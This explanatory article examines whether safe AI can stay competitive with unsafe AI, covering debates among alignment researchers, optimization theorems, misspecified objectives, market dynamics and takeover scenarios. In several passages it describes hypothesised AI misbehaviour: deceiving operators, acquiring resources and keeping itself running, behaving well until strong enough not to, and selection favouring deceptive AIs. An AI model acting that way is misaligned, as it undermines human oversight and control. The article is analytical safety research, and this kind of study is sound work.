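# General pessimism and specialist optimism about AI that is both safe and competitive

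## What is the disagreement about?

AI alignment is the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what people want, including systems more capable than the people who built them. Much of the research is about whether anyone can do this at all, but the disagreement here is about how much of a competitive disadvantage safety creates. A developer who wants a safe system has to spend time and computing power on safety and may have to give up some of the system's abilities, while a rival who ignores safety avoids both. Some people make the structural argument that safe AI will lose the competition whatever the method, because a designer who must satisfy an extra requirement can do no better than one who is free to ignore it, and will usually do worse. Researchers who work on particular safety methods often respond with the specialists' case, which is that the disadvantage could be small,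 based on how those methods work.

Outsiders have trouble weighing the structural argument against the specialists' case. The structural argument is short and easy to follow, but it gives no number, so "usually worse" could mean a loss of one percent or of nearly everything. The specialists' case includes mechanisms and sometimes numbers, but few outsiders can check it, and the specialists chose to work on the method they defend, presumably because it looked promising to them.

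### The basic terms

"Safe" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. An AI is safe if it pursues what people want and does not pursue other goals in a way that could end human control of the long-term future. An AI that manages a company's investments is still safe in this sense if it makes a bad trade, but not if it hides money from the owners so that they cannot shut it down. Many writers use "aligned" to mean much the same thing.

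The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe AI compared with an unsafe one. If a laboratory could release a model in March but works on its safety until May, the two-month delay is part of the tax. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. If the tax is so high that making the system safe would remove all its performance, the only choice is between an unsafe system and no system. Most people who use the term expect a tax somewhere between these extremes, which is a very wide range.

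A safe AI is competitive if it is nearly as capable and cheap as any other AI that people could build at the time, and available nearly as soon. Suppose an unsafe system writes a program for $100. A safe system that writes it just as well and just as soon is competitive if it costs $103, but not if it costs $1,000.

The $1,000 system might still find buyers, such as a hospital that puts caution first. But every firm or government that picks the $100 system gets ten times as much work for its money, and if one of those systems takes control of resources far beyond its owner's business, being cautious won't protect the hospital. When safe AI costs ten times as much, it helps only if nearly everyone able to build the cheaper kind agrees not to and can verify that the others comply. If it costs only 3% more, much weaker arrangements might be enough, such as ordinary prudence, fear of lawsuits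 or modest regulation. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist and one of the best-known alignment researchers, distinguishes two ways of dealing with the tax. Developers and governments can become willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it so that less willingness is needed.

The last two terms, inside view and outside view, describe ways of forecasting. An inside view is a forecast built from the details of the case at hand. Someone planning a new kitchen might list the tasks, estimate each one and arrive at three weeks. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. The same person might use the neighbours' kitchens as the reference class, learn that most took about ten weeks, and expect ten. The specialists' case is an inside view. People often treat the structural argument as the matching outside view, although it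 starts from a claim about optimization rather than a list of past cases.

### The exchange of 2016 and 2017

The dispute developed into its present form in online comment threads, mostly between people who agreed that advanced AI is dangerous. In 2016 Christiano proposed a scheme called ALBA, in which a person oversees the training of a weak AI, then uses that AI to help oversee the training of a stronger one, and so on. He meant the scheme to work with whatever AI technology turned out to be most powerful. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing writer on AI risk, was sceptical, but added that he might be too sceptical about everything. Christiano asked him which difficulty he thought hardest to overcome, or whether his view was closer to "most things don't work".

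The question was fair, because a doubt based only on the poor success rate of ambitious proposals applies equally to every version of ALBA, and no improvement to the scheme could answer it. But Dai gave specific reasons. The AI would have to defer to its owner on philosophical questions, such as what the owner would value after long reflection, and he thought almost nobody could train an AI to do so reliably. Deference would also be slow. He imagined an AI that receives an offer to merge with another AI and share resources. It cannot tell whether the terms are fair by its owner's considered standards, so it stops to ask. It warns the owner not to read the other side's arguments, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might be manipulative. Every second of delay weakens the owner's bargaining position. Dai expected that under such pressure most people would abandon deference and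 give their AI a simple fixed goal, and that the few who kept deference would fall behind.

Christiano conceded that he had not previously thought of bargaining as a source of competitive advantage. He wanted to think about it more, but still did not expect it to put safe AI at a big disadvantage. He argued that if an AI can learn good-enough answers to philosophical questions, its overseers can provide the guidance during training, when there is no time pressure. If it cannot, any other approach would face the same time pressure. He also thought Dai should have separated the problem of keeping an AI under control from the problem of making wise decisions once it is under control.

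Dai's pessimism combined a general expectation that extra requirements bring some disadvantage with a specific explanation of where that disadvantage would arise. A specialist can dispute the explanation and still accept the general expectation.

Jessica Taylor published her model of a related disagreement in early 2017, when she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. Christiano and several MIRI researchers disagreed about whether to align "messy" AI, such as neural networks trained by trial and error, or to develop "principled" AI from a theory of reasoning. Taylor listed the intuitions on each side. She thought both sides accepted that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, that it will tend by default to gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patching individual failures does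 not remove their cause.

She attributed to MIRI the conviction that confusing problems usually have simple principles behind them, which someone has to find before the confusion goes away. On this view, a neural network that predicts mathematical results does not explain how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics, because the network's own reasoning is still unexplained. Her example of a real explanation was minimax, the classic procedure for choosing a move in a game by assuming that the opponent will make the best reply. A programmer can say why a minimax program moves as it does, because an idealized human player would move for the same reason. Without such an explanation for a powerful AI, MIRI's researchers saw little reason to believe that it was safe.

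According to Taylor, Christiano's intuitions came from experience with technical problems, nearly all of which are either solvable or impossible for a good reason. A researcher should therefore keep proposing solutions while looking for a reason why none can work. On this view, safety researchers are also too small a minority in AI to expect to invent better AI than everyone else, so they should find what makes an unsafe system powerful and build a safe system that is powerful for the same reason. For example, if a system works because training adjusts millions of numerical settings to improve a measure of competence, they should try adjusting the settings to improve a measure of competence and alignment together. Taylor remained somewhat optimistic about this plan but noted that it has to work for every kind of AI that someone might build, which could be far harder than finding one good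 AI.

She also remarked that Christiano's approach looks optimistic partly because he aims for a full solution until he finds a proof that none exists. This matters to anyone who wants to cite him as believing that AI can be both safe and competitive, since a researcher can work on the ambitious version of a problem without thinking it likely to succeed. Christiano said during the discussion that one known difficulty might prove insurmountable and make his most ambitious goal unachievable.

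In his reply to Taylor's post, Dai was more pessimistic than both Christiano, who hoped to match unsafe AI using the same mainstream techniques, and MIRI, which hoped to beat it. (He allowed that some at MIRI might aim to beat unsafe AI only because they expected merely matching it to end badly.) He found it unlikely that alignment to complex human values "comes for free". He argued that a safe AI will be more complicated, and so harder to design, code, maintain and secure. A human controller at the core of a system gives attackers another target, and each new version of the system could lose the alignment of the previous one.

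Dai still thought that efficient safe AI almost certainly exists among all the possible designs. But he expected that people would need much more time and money to find and build it than to build unsafe AI, for many "messy" reasons. This position is more careful than the structural argument alone, but it is also more troublesome in one respect. If the obstacles are many and small, Christiano may find neither the solution nor the proof of impossibility he is looking for. Taylor disagreed, and thought that a long run of failures of the right kind would be nearly as informative as a proof.

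Christiano replied to Dai that he accepted that alignment would take extra work. He wanted a recipe for turning the products of a research programme, such as its hardware and training algorithms, into a safe AI that can compete with whatever the programme would otherwise have produced. The extra work should grow more slowly than the programme itself. Dai objected that having a recipe for each of two programmes does not provide a recipe for the two combined. Christiano agreed that combinations would create some new problems, and proposed to work through the combinations one by one, starting with those that developers seemed most likely to use.

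David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, then sided with Dai. He had been trying to convince people that safety and performance would trade off strongly, and was surprised that most did not find this obvious. Christiano asked for the best arguments, since he had seen few in public, and called both Krueger's position and its opposite plausible. He granted that safety in the usual sense reduces performance. He was less sure that this holds for preventing an AI from ending up in control of a large share of the world's resources, because preventing that one failure might not require much. He also granted that it takes some extra work, if only because people were already spending time on the problem. He asked whether a safe system takes 1000% more work to build, or 10%, or 0.1%, and saw no reason why it should be obvious that the figure is nearer to 100% than to 1%. He said the same of the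 overhead of running the system. He guessed that the overhead grows more slowly than the project, so it makes up a smaller share of larger projects.

Krueger made two substantive replies. First, he argued that even if a system's intelligence does not depend on its goals, this shows only that a safe system could perform as well once it exists. It leaves out the work of teaching the system human values and checking that it has learned them, and nobody yet knew how to do either. Second, he expected the most powerful systems to be opaque maximizers with few constraints, a good model of the world and many ways to act on it, and he expected that weakening any of these properties would make them much less powerful. The same properties are enough for an AI to behave well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Christiano accepted most of this description of powerful AI but did not conclude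 that such a system would be dangerous, because he thought people could examine what it was optimizing and sometimes rule the danger out.

The closest thing to a crux in the exchange is what making AI safe requires. Safety would make AI much less competitive if it means removing the features that make AI powerful, but perhaps only slightly less competitive if it means checking and steering a system that keeps those features. The structural argument alone does not establish which is the case.

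Nobody in the exchange measured anything. Christiano's percentages marked out a range and were not estimates, and Krueger gave no figure. The disagreement was not settled afterwards. The summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, a later interview, describes many of his disagreements with MIRI as still messy and imprecise. In a more recent thread, included in his collected *Comments + Replies*, Krueger still names the strength of competitive pressure as a point of dispute. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, answers him there with a thought experiment about two AI companies. One cares only that its AI systems and their successors hold power. The other wants its human members to stay in charge, and starts at random anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead. Greenblatt thinks it reasonably likely that about a month of delay for safety work would be enough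 for the second company. If all starting positions in that range are equally likely and the leader takes everything, a month's delay cuts the second company's chance of winning from one half to one third. Greenblatt questions whether the leader would take everything.

### What depends on the answer

The size of the tax first affects how to divide effort between technical research and coordination, meaning agreements, laws and institutions that restrain the building of unsafe AI. Krueger wanted to work directly on the coordination problem before AI development accelerates. Dai thought that relying on technical work alone would waste most of the available chances, since the conditions for its success seemed unlikely to hold, but he did not ask anyone to stop it. Christiano welcomed work on coordination but gave two reasons for staying with the technical side. The first was that technical work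 might succeed even if coordination fails. The second was that if technical work fails, convincing evidence of how hard the problem is would help persuade AI researchers to coordinate. He acknowledged that a demonstration that control is impossible would remove the first reason, and that an effective agreement among researchers to restrict dangerous AI would seriously undermine the second.

People who underestimate the tax will neglect agreements that turn out to be necessary, and such agreements between rival companies or governments take years to negotiate. If people overestimate it, they will spend those years asking the world to give up a technology that researchers could have made safe with a sacrifice most developers would have accepted.

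The answer also affects whether a safety-minded group should build advanced AI at all. Such a group can justify joining the race if it expects to produce a safe system that can compete with the others. If safe systems will lose regardless, joining adds another competitor without making anyone safer. Dai had opposed MIRI's move into AI research for a similar reason when it was still called the Singularity Institute. He thought it had fewer resources than its rivals and would have to choose a design it could predictably make safe, while they could choose mainly for capability. He would have preferred it to look for another way to make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

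## Does it follow from mathematics that a safe design performs worse?

The structural argument rests on a theorem that nobody disputes. Let D be the set of all designs that people could build, let S be the set of the safe ones, and let f(d) be a number that measures how well design d performs. Since every safe design also belongs to D,

$$\max_{d \in S} f(d) \le \max_{d \in D} f(d).$$

The proof is that a designer who does not care about safety can still build the best safe design, and so can always do at least as well as one who must stay inside S.

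The sign in the middle means "at most", and the two sides are equal whenever one of the best designs overall is safe. The same theorem holds if S is the set of programs whose code has an even number of characters, a requirement that doesn't reduce performance because a programmer can add a space. It also holds if S is the set of aeroplanes without wings, a requirement that reduces performance a great deal. So the theorem shows that the best safe design is no better than the best design overall, but not whether it is worse or by how much.

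The theorem also compares safe designs with all designs, but people usually want to compare them with unsafe ones. The theorem would still hold if the best design overall were safe and every unsafe design were worse. You have to know something about the designs to conclude that some unsafe AI outperforms every safe one.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent works for x hours at a time before a person checks its work. Frequent checks waste time, but errors pile up if the checks are too far apart. Let performance be 100 − (x − 10)², which peaks at 100 when x is 10. A safety rule sets an upper limit on x.

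| Limit | Best allowed x | Performance | Cost of the limit | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 12 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| x ≤ 9 | 9 | 99 | 1 | 2 |
| x ≤ 5 | 5 | 75 | 25 | 10 |

The limit of 12 hours has no effect, because the designer would not have gone past 10 anyway. The limits of 9 and 5 hours rule out the setting that the designer would have chosen, so they are binding constraints. The last column gives what economists call the shadow price, the rate at which performance rises as the limit is loosened. For example, moving the limit from 9 to 9.1 hours raises performance from 99 to 99.19, a rate of nearly 2 per hour.

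In this example, the first hour below the optimum lowers performance by 1 and the fifth lowers it by a further 9. The top of a smooth curve is almost flat, so small departures from it make very little difference. A tenth of an hour lowers performance by only 0.01. Optimists can therefore argue mathematically that the alignment tax will be tiny if a safe design lies close to the best design overall and performance varies smoothly between them.

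This can fail in two ways. First, many small departures can add up. A design with a hundred such settings, each one unit away from its best value, would lose 100 points if the losses add. The many "messy" obstacles Dai expects would be an example of this. Second, the best setting might not be at a smooth peak. If performance is 10x and the hardware allows nothing above x = 10, the best setting is at the edge of the range, where performance is still rising. Limiting x to 9 then lowers performance by 10 points instead of 1.

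Some researchers use the flatness deliberately. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to train language models for safety that favours steps which, to a first approximation, don't change a proxy for general ability. The paper defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. That number could be negative, because a model might score higher after the training. The performance gap in the theorem is measured against the best model anyone could have built, so it can never be negative.

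### Reasons to expect a cost

The best-known reason to expect the safety constraint to bind comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*. If a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care about one of those variables. For example, if a cleaning robot is scored only on speed, and taking care around the vases uses any time at all, the robot gets its highest score by taking no care.

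This weakens the reassurance about smooth peaks, because the best setting for a neglected variable is often at the end of its range, like the hardware limit above. There, even the first step back may noticeably reduce performance. Earlier in the passage, which AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces more fully, Russell argues that human values are very hard to pin down, so an objective will probably leave something out. He adds that a capable system will act to keep itself running and acquire resources in order to succeed at its task, which makes the omission more dangerous.

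Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about L attributes of the world, and more of each is better. A robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimization converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

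Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise as high as 20, when all four are at 5. But the system keeps going until revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 each and the others are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

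With the same numbers, the measured goal, which is revenue plus engagement, reaches 14.1 without a safety rule. A rule that keeps diversity and well-being at 5 each lowers it to 10, a loss of 29%. A rule that keeps them at 1 each lowers it by only 1%. So the optimizer does push the neglected variables to an extreme, as Russell warned, but moving them slightly away from it reduces the measured goal very little. This depends on the squares in the resource limit. If the limit were instead a plain sum of at most 20 for the four variables, the first unit of protection would reduce the measured goal as much as the fifth.

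A second theorem in the paper gives conditions under which any incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns on every attribute are one natural way to meet the first condition. The conditions matter, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an unmentioned attribute to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), recorded three concerns in its published meta-review: whether the results apply to current real-world settings, how hard the conditions and results are to understand, and one that it described only as more philosophical.

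Ordinary engineering gives some reason to expect a safe design to perform worse. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes trade-offs between safety and performance as omnipresent in engineered systems. In its example, an engineer who guarantees that a simple controller for an industrial plant can withstand the worst disturbances gives up some average performance. But the paper calls these trade-offs poorly understood for language models.

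Some people go much further than the theorem and claim that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, another agent achieves even more of it unsafely. If this is true, requiring safety nearly always lowers the best achievable performance. The claim is plausible for open-ended goals such as making money, because an agent willing to steal has options that an honest agent lacks. But the unsafe agent might make only one extra dollar, and the claim doesn't imply that anyone can find such an agent. The claim may also hold only above some level of ability, since agents too weak to do serious damage are safe whatever they try. In that case, a small performance loss from making weak systems safe would be poor evidence about the loss for strong ones.

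Sometimes a safe design provably performs worse. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) considers systems that may answer a question or abstain. It calls a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It proves that an accurate and trusted system must fail at some tasks that people can solve with a proof.

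The argument adapts results by Gödel and Turing. For any system that judges whether programs eventually stop, someone can write a program that runs the system on the program's own code, loops forever if the output is "this program stops", and stops at once otherwise. An accurate system can't output "this program stops", because that would make the answer false. So the program does stop, and anyone who trusts the system can work this out, although the system itself has to abstain or fail.

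This is a real limit, but it gives an unsafe rival little advantage. If an inaccurate system certifies that its own version of the program stops, the program loops and the certificate is wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since a system fails it if there is even one task that a person can solve and the system never can. The theorem does not show how often such tasks come up in paid work. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities, but point out that looser definitions, still useful in practice, might allow all three properties at once.

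Writers sometimes treat the loss as certain without a proof of this kind. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice", but a definition can't show that the loss is inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the measurements as a reason to test safety and usefulness together, not to assume an unavoidable loss. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) do offer a theory, but it covers the opposite effect, in which training a model for a particular task erodes its safety. Even in this theory of "fundamental" trade-offs, the size of the loss depends on the similarity of the data, the overlap of the contexts and the shape of the function that training minimizes.

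### When a restriction costs nothing or helps

The theorem compares the best designs that exist, but developers can use only the best designs they find. Suppose there are 10,000 possible designs and 100 of them are good. A team that tests 50 designs at random has about a 40% chance of finding a good one. Now suppose a safety rule leaves only 1,000 designs, of which 50 are good. The rule excludes half of the good designs, but the team's chance rises to about 93%.

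This works only because good designs are more common among those the rule allows. If they were rarer there, the rule would also hurt the search. A rival could copy the rule once it turned out to help. The advantage would then disappear, but the rival would be building safe systems too.

A similar, well-studied question in machine learning is whether a model that people can understand must be less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that this is false for many problems. When the data are noisy, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better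 than logistic regression, a simple standard technique. Power engineers could understand the simple model, so they could point out faults in the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a single small decision tree matched the complex models in a credit-scoring competition, although the organizers had believed that no model could be both understandable and accurate. People can also mistake the results of a poor search for a real trade-off. Rudin thinks Breiman did this when he gave decision trees a "B" for prediction, because he judged them by a 1984 method that did not search for the best tree. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) adds that finding a good understandable model can take a lot of computation, even when many exist. A constraint that doesn't reduce performance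 can therefore still take a lot of research to satisfy.

Much of this may not apply to advanced AI. Rudin says the effect may be weaker where the data make the right answer nearly certain, as in recognizing a chair in a photograph, and she includes vision and language among such problems. Very large neural networks dominate both fields. The cases show that it is a bad general rule to assume an extra requirement must reduce accuracy, but most of them involve problems unlike those the largest AI systems excel at.

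The number that a designer maximizes may also be a poor measure of what the designer wants. In the recommender example, the rule that keeps diversity and well-being at 5 lowers the measured goal by 29% but raises the total value from 14.1 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that if the robot must keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, and its objective matches the person's values on the rest, any gain on the objective is also a gain for the person. They admit that this restriction is hard to impose on a large and unknown set of attributes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that propose to limit how hard a system optimizes a faulty objective.

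The paper also shows that, under certain assumptions, a person who keeps updating the robot's objective can steer it to the best possible outcome if the robot leaves alone any attributes the objective doesn't mention. But the robot is safe during these updates only if it changes the world no faster than the person can react, and a competitor without that speed limit might get ahead. The designers' own values don't necessarily help either. If advertising revenue decides which company survives, a company that protects its community can lose even though it produces more total value.

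But customers often prefer the restricted product. A base language model, trained only to continue text, can produce nearly any kind of writing, most of it useless to a customer with a question. Developers then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. This training greatly narrows the range of text the model is likely to produce, and it also makes the model valuable for most work. Similarly, a delivery robot that can do anything but sometimes crashes into people is worth less than one that can only make deliveries. The range of things a system might do is therefore a poor choice for f in the theorem.

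Some dangerous abilities may have no commercial value. In the classic story of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, the AI kills everyone because it is planning over billions of years. No company needs a plan that long, so forbidding one would barely make the AI less useful. But shorter plans are harder to divide into useful and dangerous ones. Planning for a week is worth more than planning for an hour, and planning for a year may be worth even more, so developers have a reason to keep extending the horizon. Researchers would also need a reliable way to impose a limit on planning. And a system with a three-month plan might still treat people as a threat during those three months.

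### The "no free lunch" theorems

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) compares search algorithms, which look for a good solution by trying one candidate after another. It proves that, averaged over all possible problems, every algorithm performs equally well as long as it never tries the same candidate twice. If one algorithm beats another on some problems, it must lose by as much on the rest. People sometimes cite these theorems as proof that safety must reduce performance, but the theorems don't prove that.

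An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box contains either a 0 or a 1, so there are eight ways to fill them. Someone who opens the left box first finds a 1 in four of the eight cases, and so does someone who opens the right box first. A clever rule for choosing the second box doesn't help, because whatever the first box contained, the second contains a 1 in half of the remaining cases.

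These theorems compare algorithms across many problems, whereas the structural argument compares safe and unsafe designs on the problems that people want to solve. Taken literally, the theorems would even undermine that argument, because if all algorithms do equally well on average, a cautious one does as well as a reckless one, and both do as well as guessing.

The average also includes a vast number of problems with no pattern. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that algorithms tie on a set of equally likely problems exactly when shuffling the scores among the candidates in any problem produces another problem in the set. They report that sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. If the heights on a map of the Alps were shuffled, for example, the result would no longer look like mountains. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues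 (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, found that real data sets are highly structured and that very different subjects share much of this structure. In their experiments, neural networks designed for images could learn from data on airline delays. They argue that a flexible model that favors simple solutions can do well on a wide range of problems.

The no free lunch theorems don't prove the optimists right either. Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that he meant the average over all problems as a tool for studying how algorithms relate to problems, not as a description of the world. Real problems have structure, but that alone doesn't show which algorithm to use. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems at hand. Similarly, how much performance is lost by making a design safe depends on which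 designs are safe and what people need them to do.

### How the cost grows with the project

A safety method can add little effort to one project and a prohibitive amount to another, so measuring that effort at a single project size may be misleading. Suppose one method adds 10% to the effort of any project, while another adds the square root of the effort. On a project of 10,000 units, the first method adds 1,000 units and the second adds 100, or 1%. On a project of 1,000,000 units, the first adds 100,000 and the second adds 1,000, or 0.1%. Below 100 units, the square-root method adds more than the first. The effort added by the square-root method is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the project.

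Christiano was hoping for this kind of penalty in his exchange with Dai. His *Desiderata for AI alignment* counts an alignment strategy as successful if the share of resources that goes to alignment research and to running the safety measures falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. He cares about how much people have to sacrifice for safety, since a safe option trivially exists (anyone can build a spreadsheet instead of an unsafe AI). He also warns that once a method is clearly uncompetitive, it is very hard to tell by how much, and researchers tend to underestimate the gap.

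Whether safety costs are sublinear depends on where they come from. A training method that a laboratory develops once and applies to every later model could become a negligible part of the budget. If a person has to approve every action, the cost rises with the number of actions, so its share of the budget stays constant unless the person can approve more actions in the same time. Safety could even take a growing share of the effort because of the combinations of techniques that worried Dai. Ten techniques make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and most of those pairs might need separate work. Christiano's plan to start with the most likely combinations would help only if developers use few of the others.

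### What the argument still needs

To get from the theorem to the conclusion that safe AI will lose, someone has to add these premises:

- None of the best designs is safe, so the safety requirement is a binding constraint.
- The best safe design performs much worse than the best design overall, and not just slightly worse.
- Developers who ignore safety can find better designs with the time and money they have.
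- Unsafe designs do better on whatever decides the competition, such as sales, military strength or control of resources.
- The cost of safety does not shrink to a negligible share as AI projects grow.
- The disadvantage that remains is large enough to lose the competition.

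## Does a small disadvantage decide the competition?

A company can be at a disadvantage and still keep nearly half the market for decades. Suppose a safe company and an unsafe one start with equal resources and reinvest everything they earn. If the unsafe company's (continuously compounded) growth rate is higher by g per year, then after t years the safe company's share of their combined resources is

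$$\frac{1}{1+e^{gt}}.$$

| Growth gap per year | Share after 10 years | Share after 30 years | Years until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.5% | 42.6% | 220 |
| 3% | 42.6% | 28.9% | 73 |
| 10% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 22 |
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.01% | 7 |

A permanent gap of any size eventually reduces the safe method's share to nothing, so the pessimists are right in the very long run. But a gap of 1% takes centuries to do this, which leaves time to improve the safe method or outlaw the unsafe one.

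The growth gap depends on both the alignment tax and the industry's growth rate. If both companies would grow at a rate r without safety measures, and the safe one loses a fraction τ of its output to these measures, the gap is τr. A 10% tax in an industry that grows by 30% a year gives a gap of 3 percentage points, and the safe company still holds 42.6% after ten years. If AI makes the industry grow ten times as fast, the same tax gives a gap of 30 points and leaves the company with less than 5%.

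A single delay, by contrast, doesn't compound. A company that starts two months late ends up with about 49% of the combined resources in the slower industry and about 38% in the faster one, and its share then stays constant.

These figures don't account for increasing returns, where a lead produces a bigger lead. For example, a company with better AI can use it for AI research, so its growth rate rises as it pulls ahead. In a winner-take-all contest, such as a war or a race for a decisive technology, the runner-up may get nothing even if it came close.

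### Performance, cost and date

A safe AI can fall behind by being less capable, more expensive or later, and how much each matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo (2020) describes three scenarios in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. In the first, an AI that reaches a certain level improves so rapidly that its owner soon has power over everyone else. A rival project that needs 100 more days loses, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. In the second, billions of AI agents take over the economy over several decades, so cost and performance matter a great deal and the starting date hardly matters. In the third, factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the quality of their AI advisers matters most.

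The best safety method may therefore depend on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo guesses that training AIs to have human values would take a long time to get right but then cost little, which suits the gradual scenario. He thinks AIs that avoid large effects on the world might compete well in an ordinary economy but be nearly useless as advisers to world leaders.

He also sees a tension in how long the contest lasts. A quick contest may leave no time to make the AI safe, while a long enough one lets small differences in cost and performance decide it. He suggests that perhaps people should hope for something in between.

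### How much slack the market has

Small differences matter more when customers can switch easily. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for models that other companies build into their software, because those companies can easily change suppliers. His example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with cautious restrictions. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and more people adopted them, although Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

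Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) that a small disadvantage from alignment is decisive only in an efficient market, where rivals quickly exploit any advantage. He expected the market for advanced AI to be very inefficient, dominated by a few large, fairly conservative companies. As evidence, he noted that OpenAI had probably held GPT-4 for months before its partial release in Microsoft's Bing, and that Google had many unreleased models.

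The general point holds, since a company with large profits or a long lead can spend some money or time on safety. But Millidge also thought that the race between Google and the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership would soon settle into a comfortable oligopoly. That had not happened by late 2026, when OpenAI was asking for shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Competition among a few firms can still leave them little slack if each thinks the prize is enormous.

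His other objection is that governments can require all companies to bear the tax. If every company's costs rise by 10%, none gains an advantage over the others. He cites nuclear power, which regulation has slowed drastically, though he thinks there was less reason to slow it than AI. A requirement like this on AI companies works only where it can be enforced, and a company in another country may still gain by ignoring it.

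Companies might also avoid paying the safety tax on every task. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes using expensive, very safe agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that could lead to catastrophe. If such an agent costs ten times as much and handles 1% of tasks, and all tasks would otherwise cost the same, the bill rises by only 9%. But someone would have to recognize the dangerous tasks in advance, which may be hard if the worry is an AI that behaves well on ordinary work until it sees an opportunity.

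### Why pessimists expect competition to wear values away

The blogger Scott Alexander gave the pessimistic argument its best-known form in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1, so they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm uses one, they all earn $700. Then one farmer switches his filter off and earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others have the same incentive, so they switch theirs off too, until nobody earns anything again. Alexander thinks the same process can destroy anything people value if giving it up brings an advantage.

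Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reached a similar conclusion in 2023 by comparing AI development to evolution. AIs differ, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies and armies make more copies of those that serve them best. He expects this process to favour selfish and deceptive AIs, because these traits can help an AI spread. But the outcome also depends on who does the selecting. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by selecting for tameness, and customers could likewise select for honest AIs if they could tell which ones were honest.

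The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, said Alexander's essay doesn't separate two problems well enough. In the first, competition makes everyone worse off by their own standards, as with the fish farmers or two countries in an arms race. They would all prefer an agreement if they could trust one another to keep it. In the second, one side's values are themselves an advantage. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. They would gain nothing from an agreement to slow down, because they don't see the burning as a loss.

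This second problem would remain even if researchers could give an AI any values they liked with no extra effort. An AI that refuses to lie or steal has fewer options than one that doesn't, and an AI that has to protect fragile humans has a weakness that its rival lacks. Carlsmith is optimistic that coordination can solve many problems of the first kind. For the second, he thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, although he also finds the necessary control frightening.

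The size of the locusts' gain is unknown. One respondent to the talk puts the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and so expects that ignoring the locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. The locusts' advantage would matter less if they couldn't take what others already held.

### Can a safe AI use the same strategies?

Jessica Taylor argues that good values need not be a handicap. Suppose unsafe AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans with safe AI control 99%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unsafe AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the unsafe AI, then by symmetry the groups should together end up with 99% of the influence. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one that works for people would both earn money and build factories, and would differ only in what they did with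 the proceeds.

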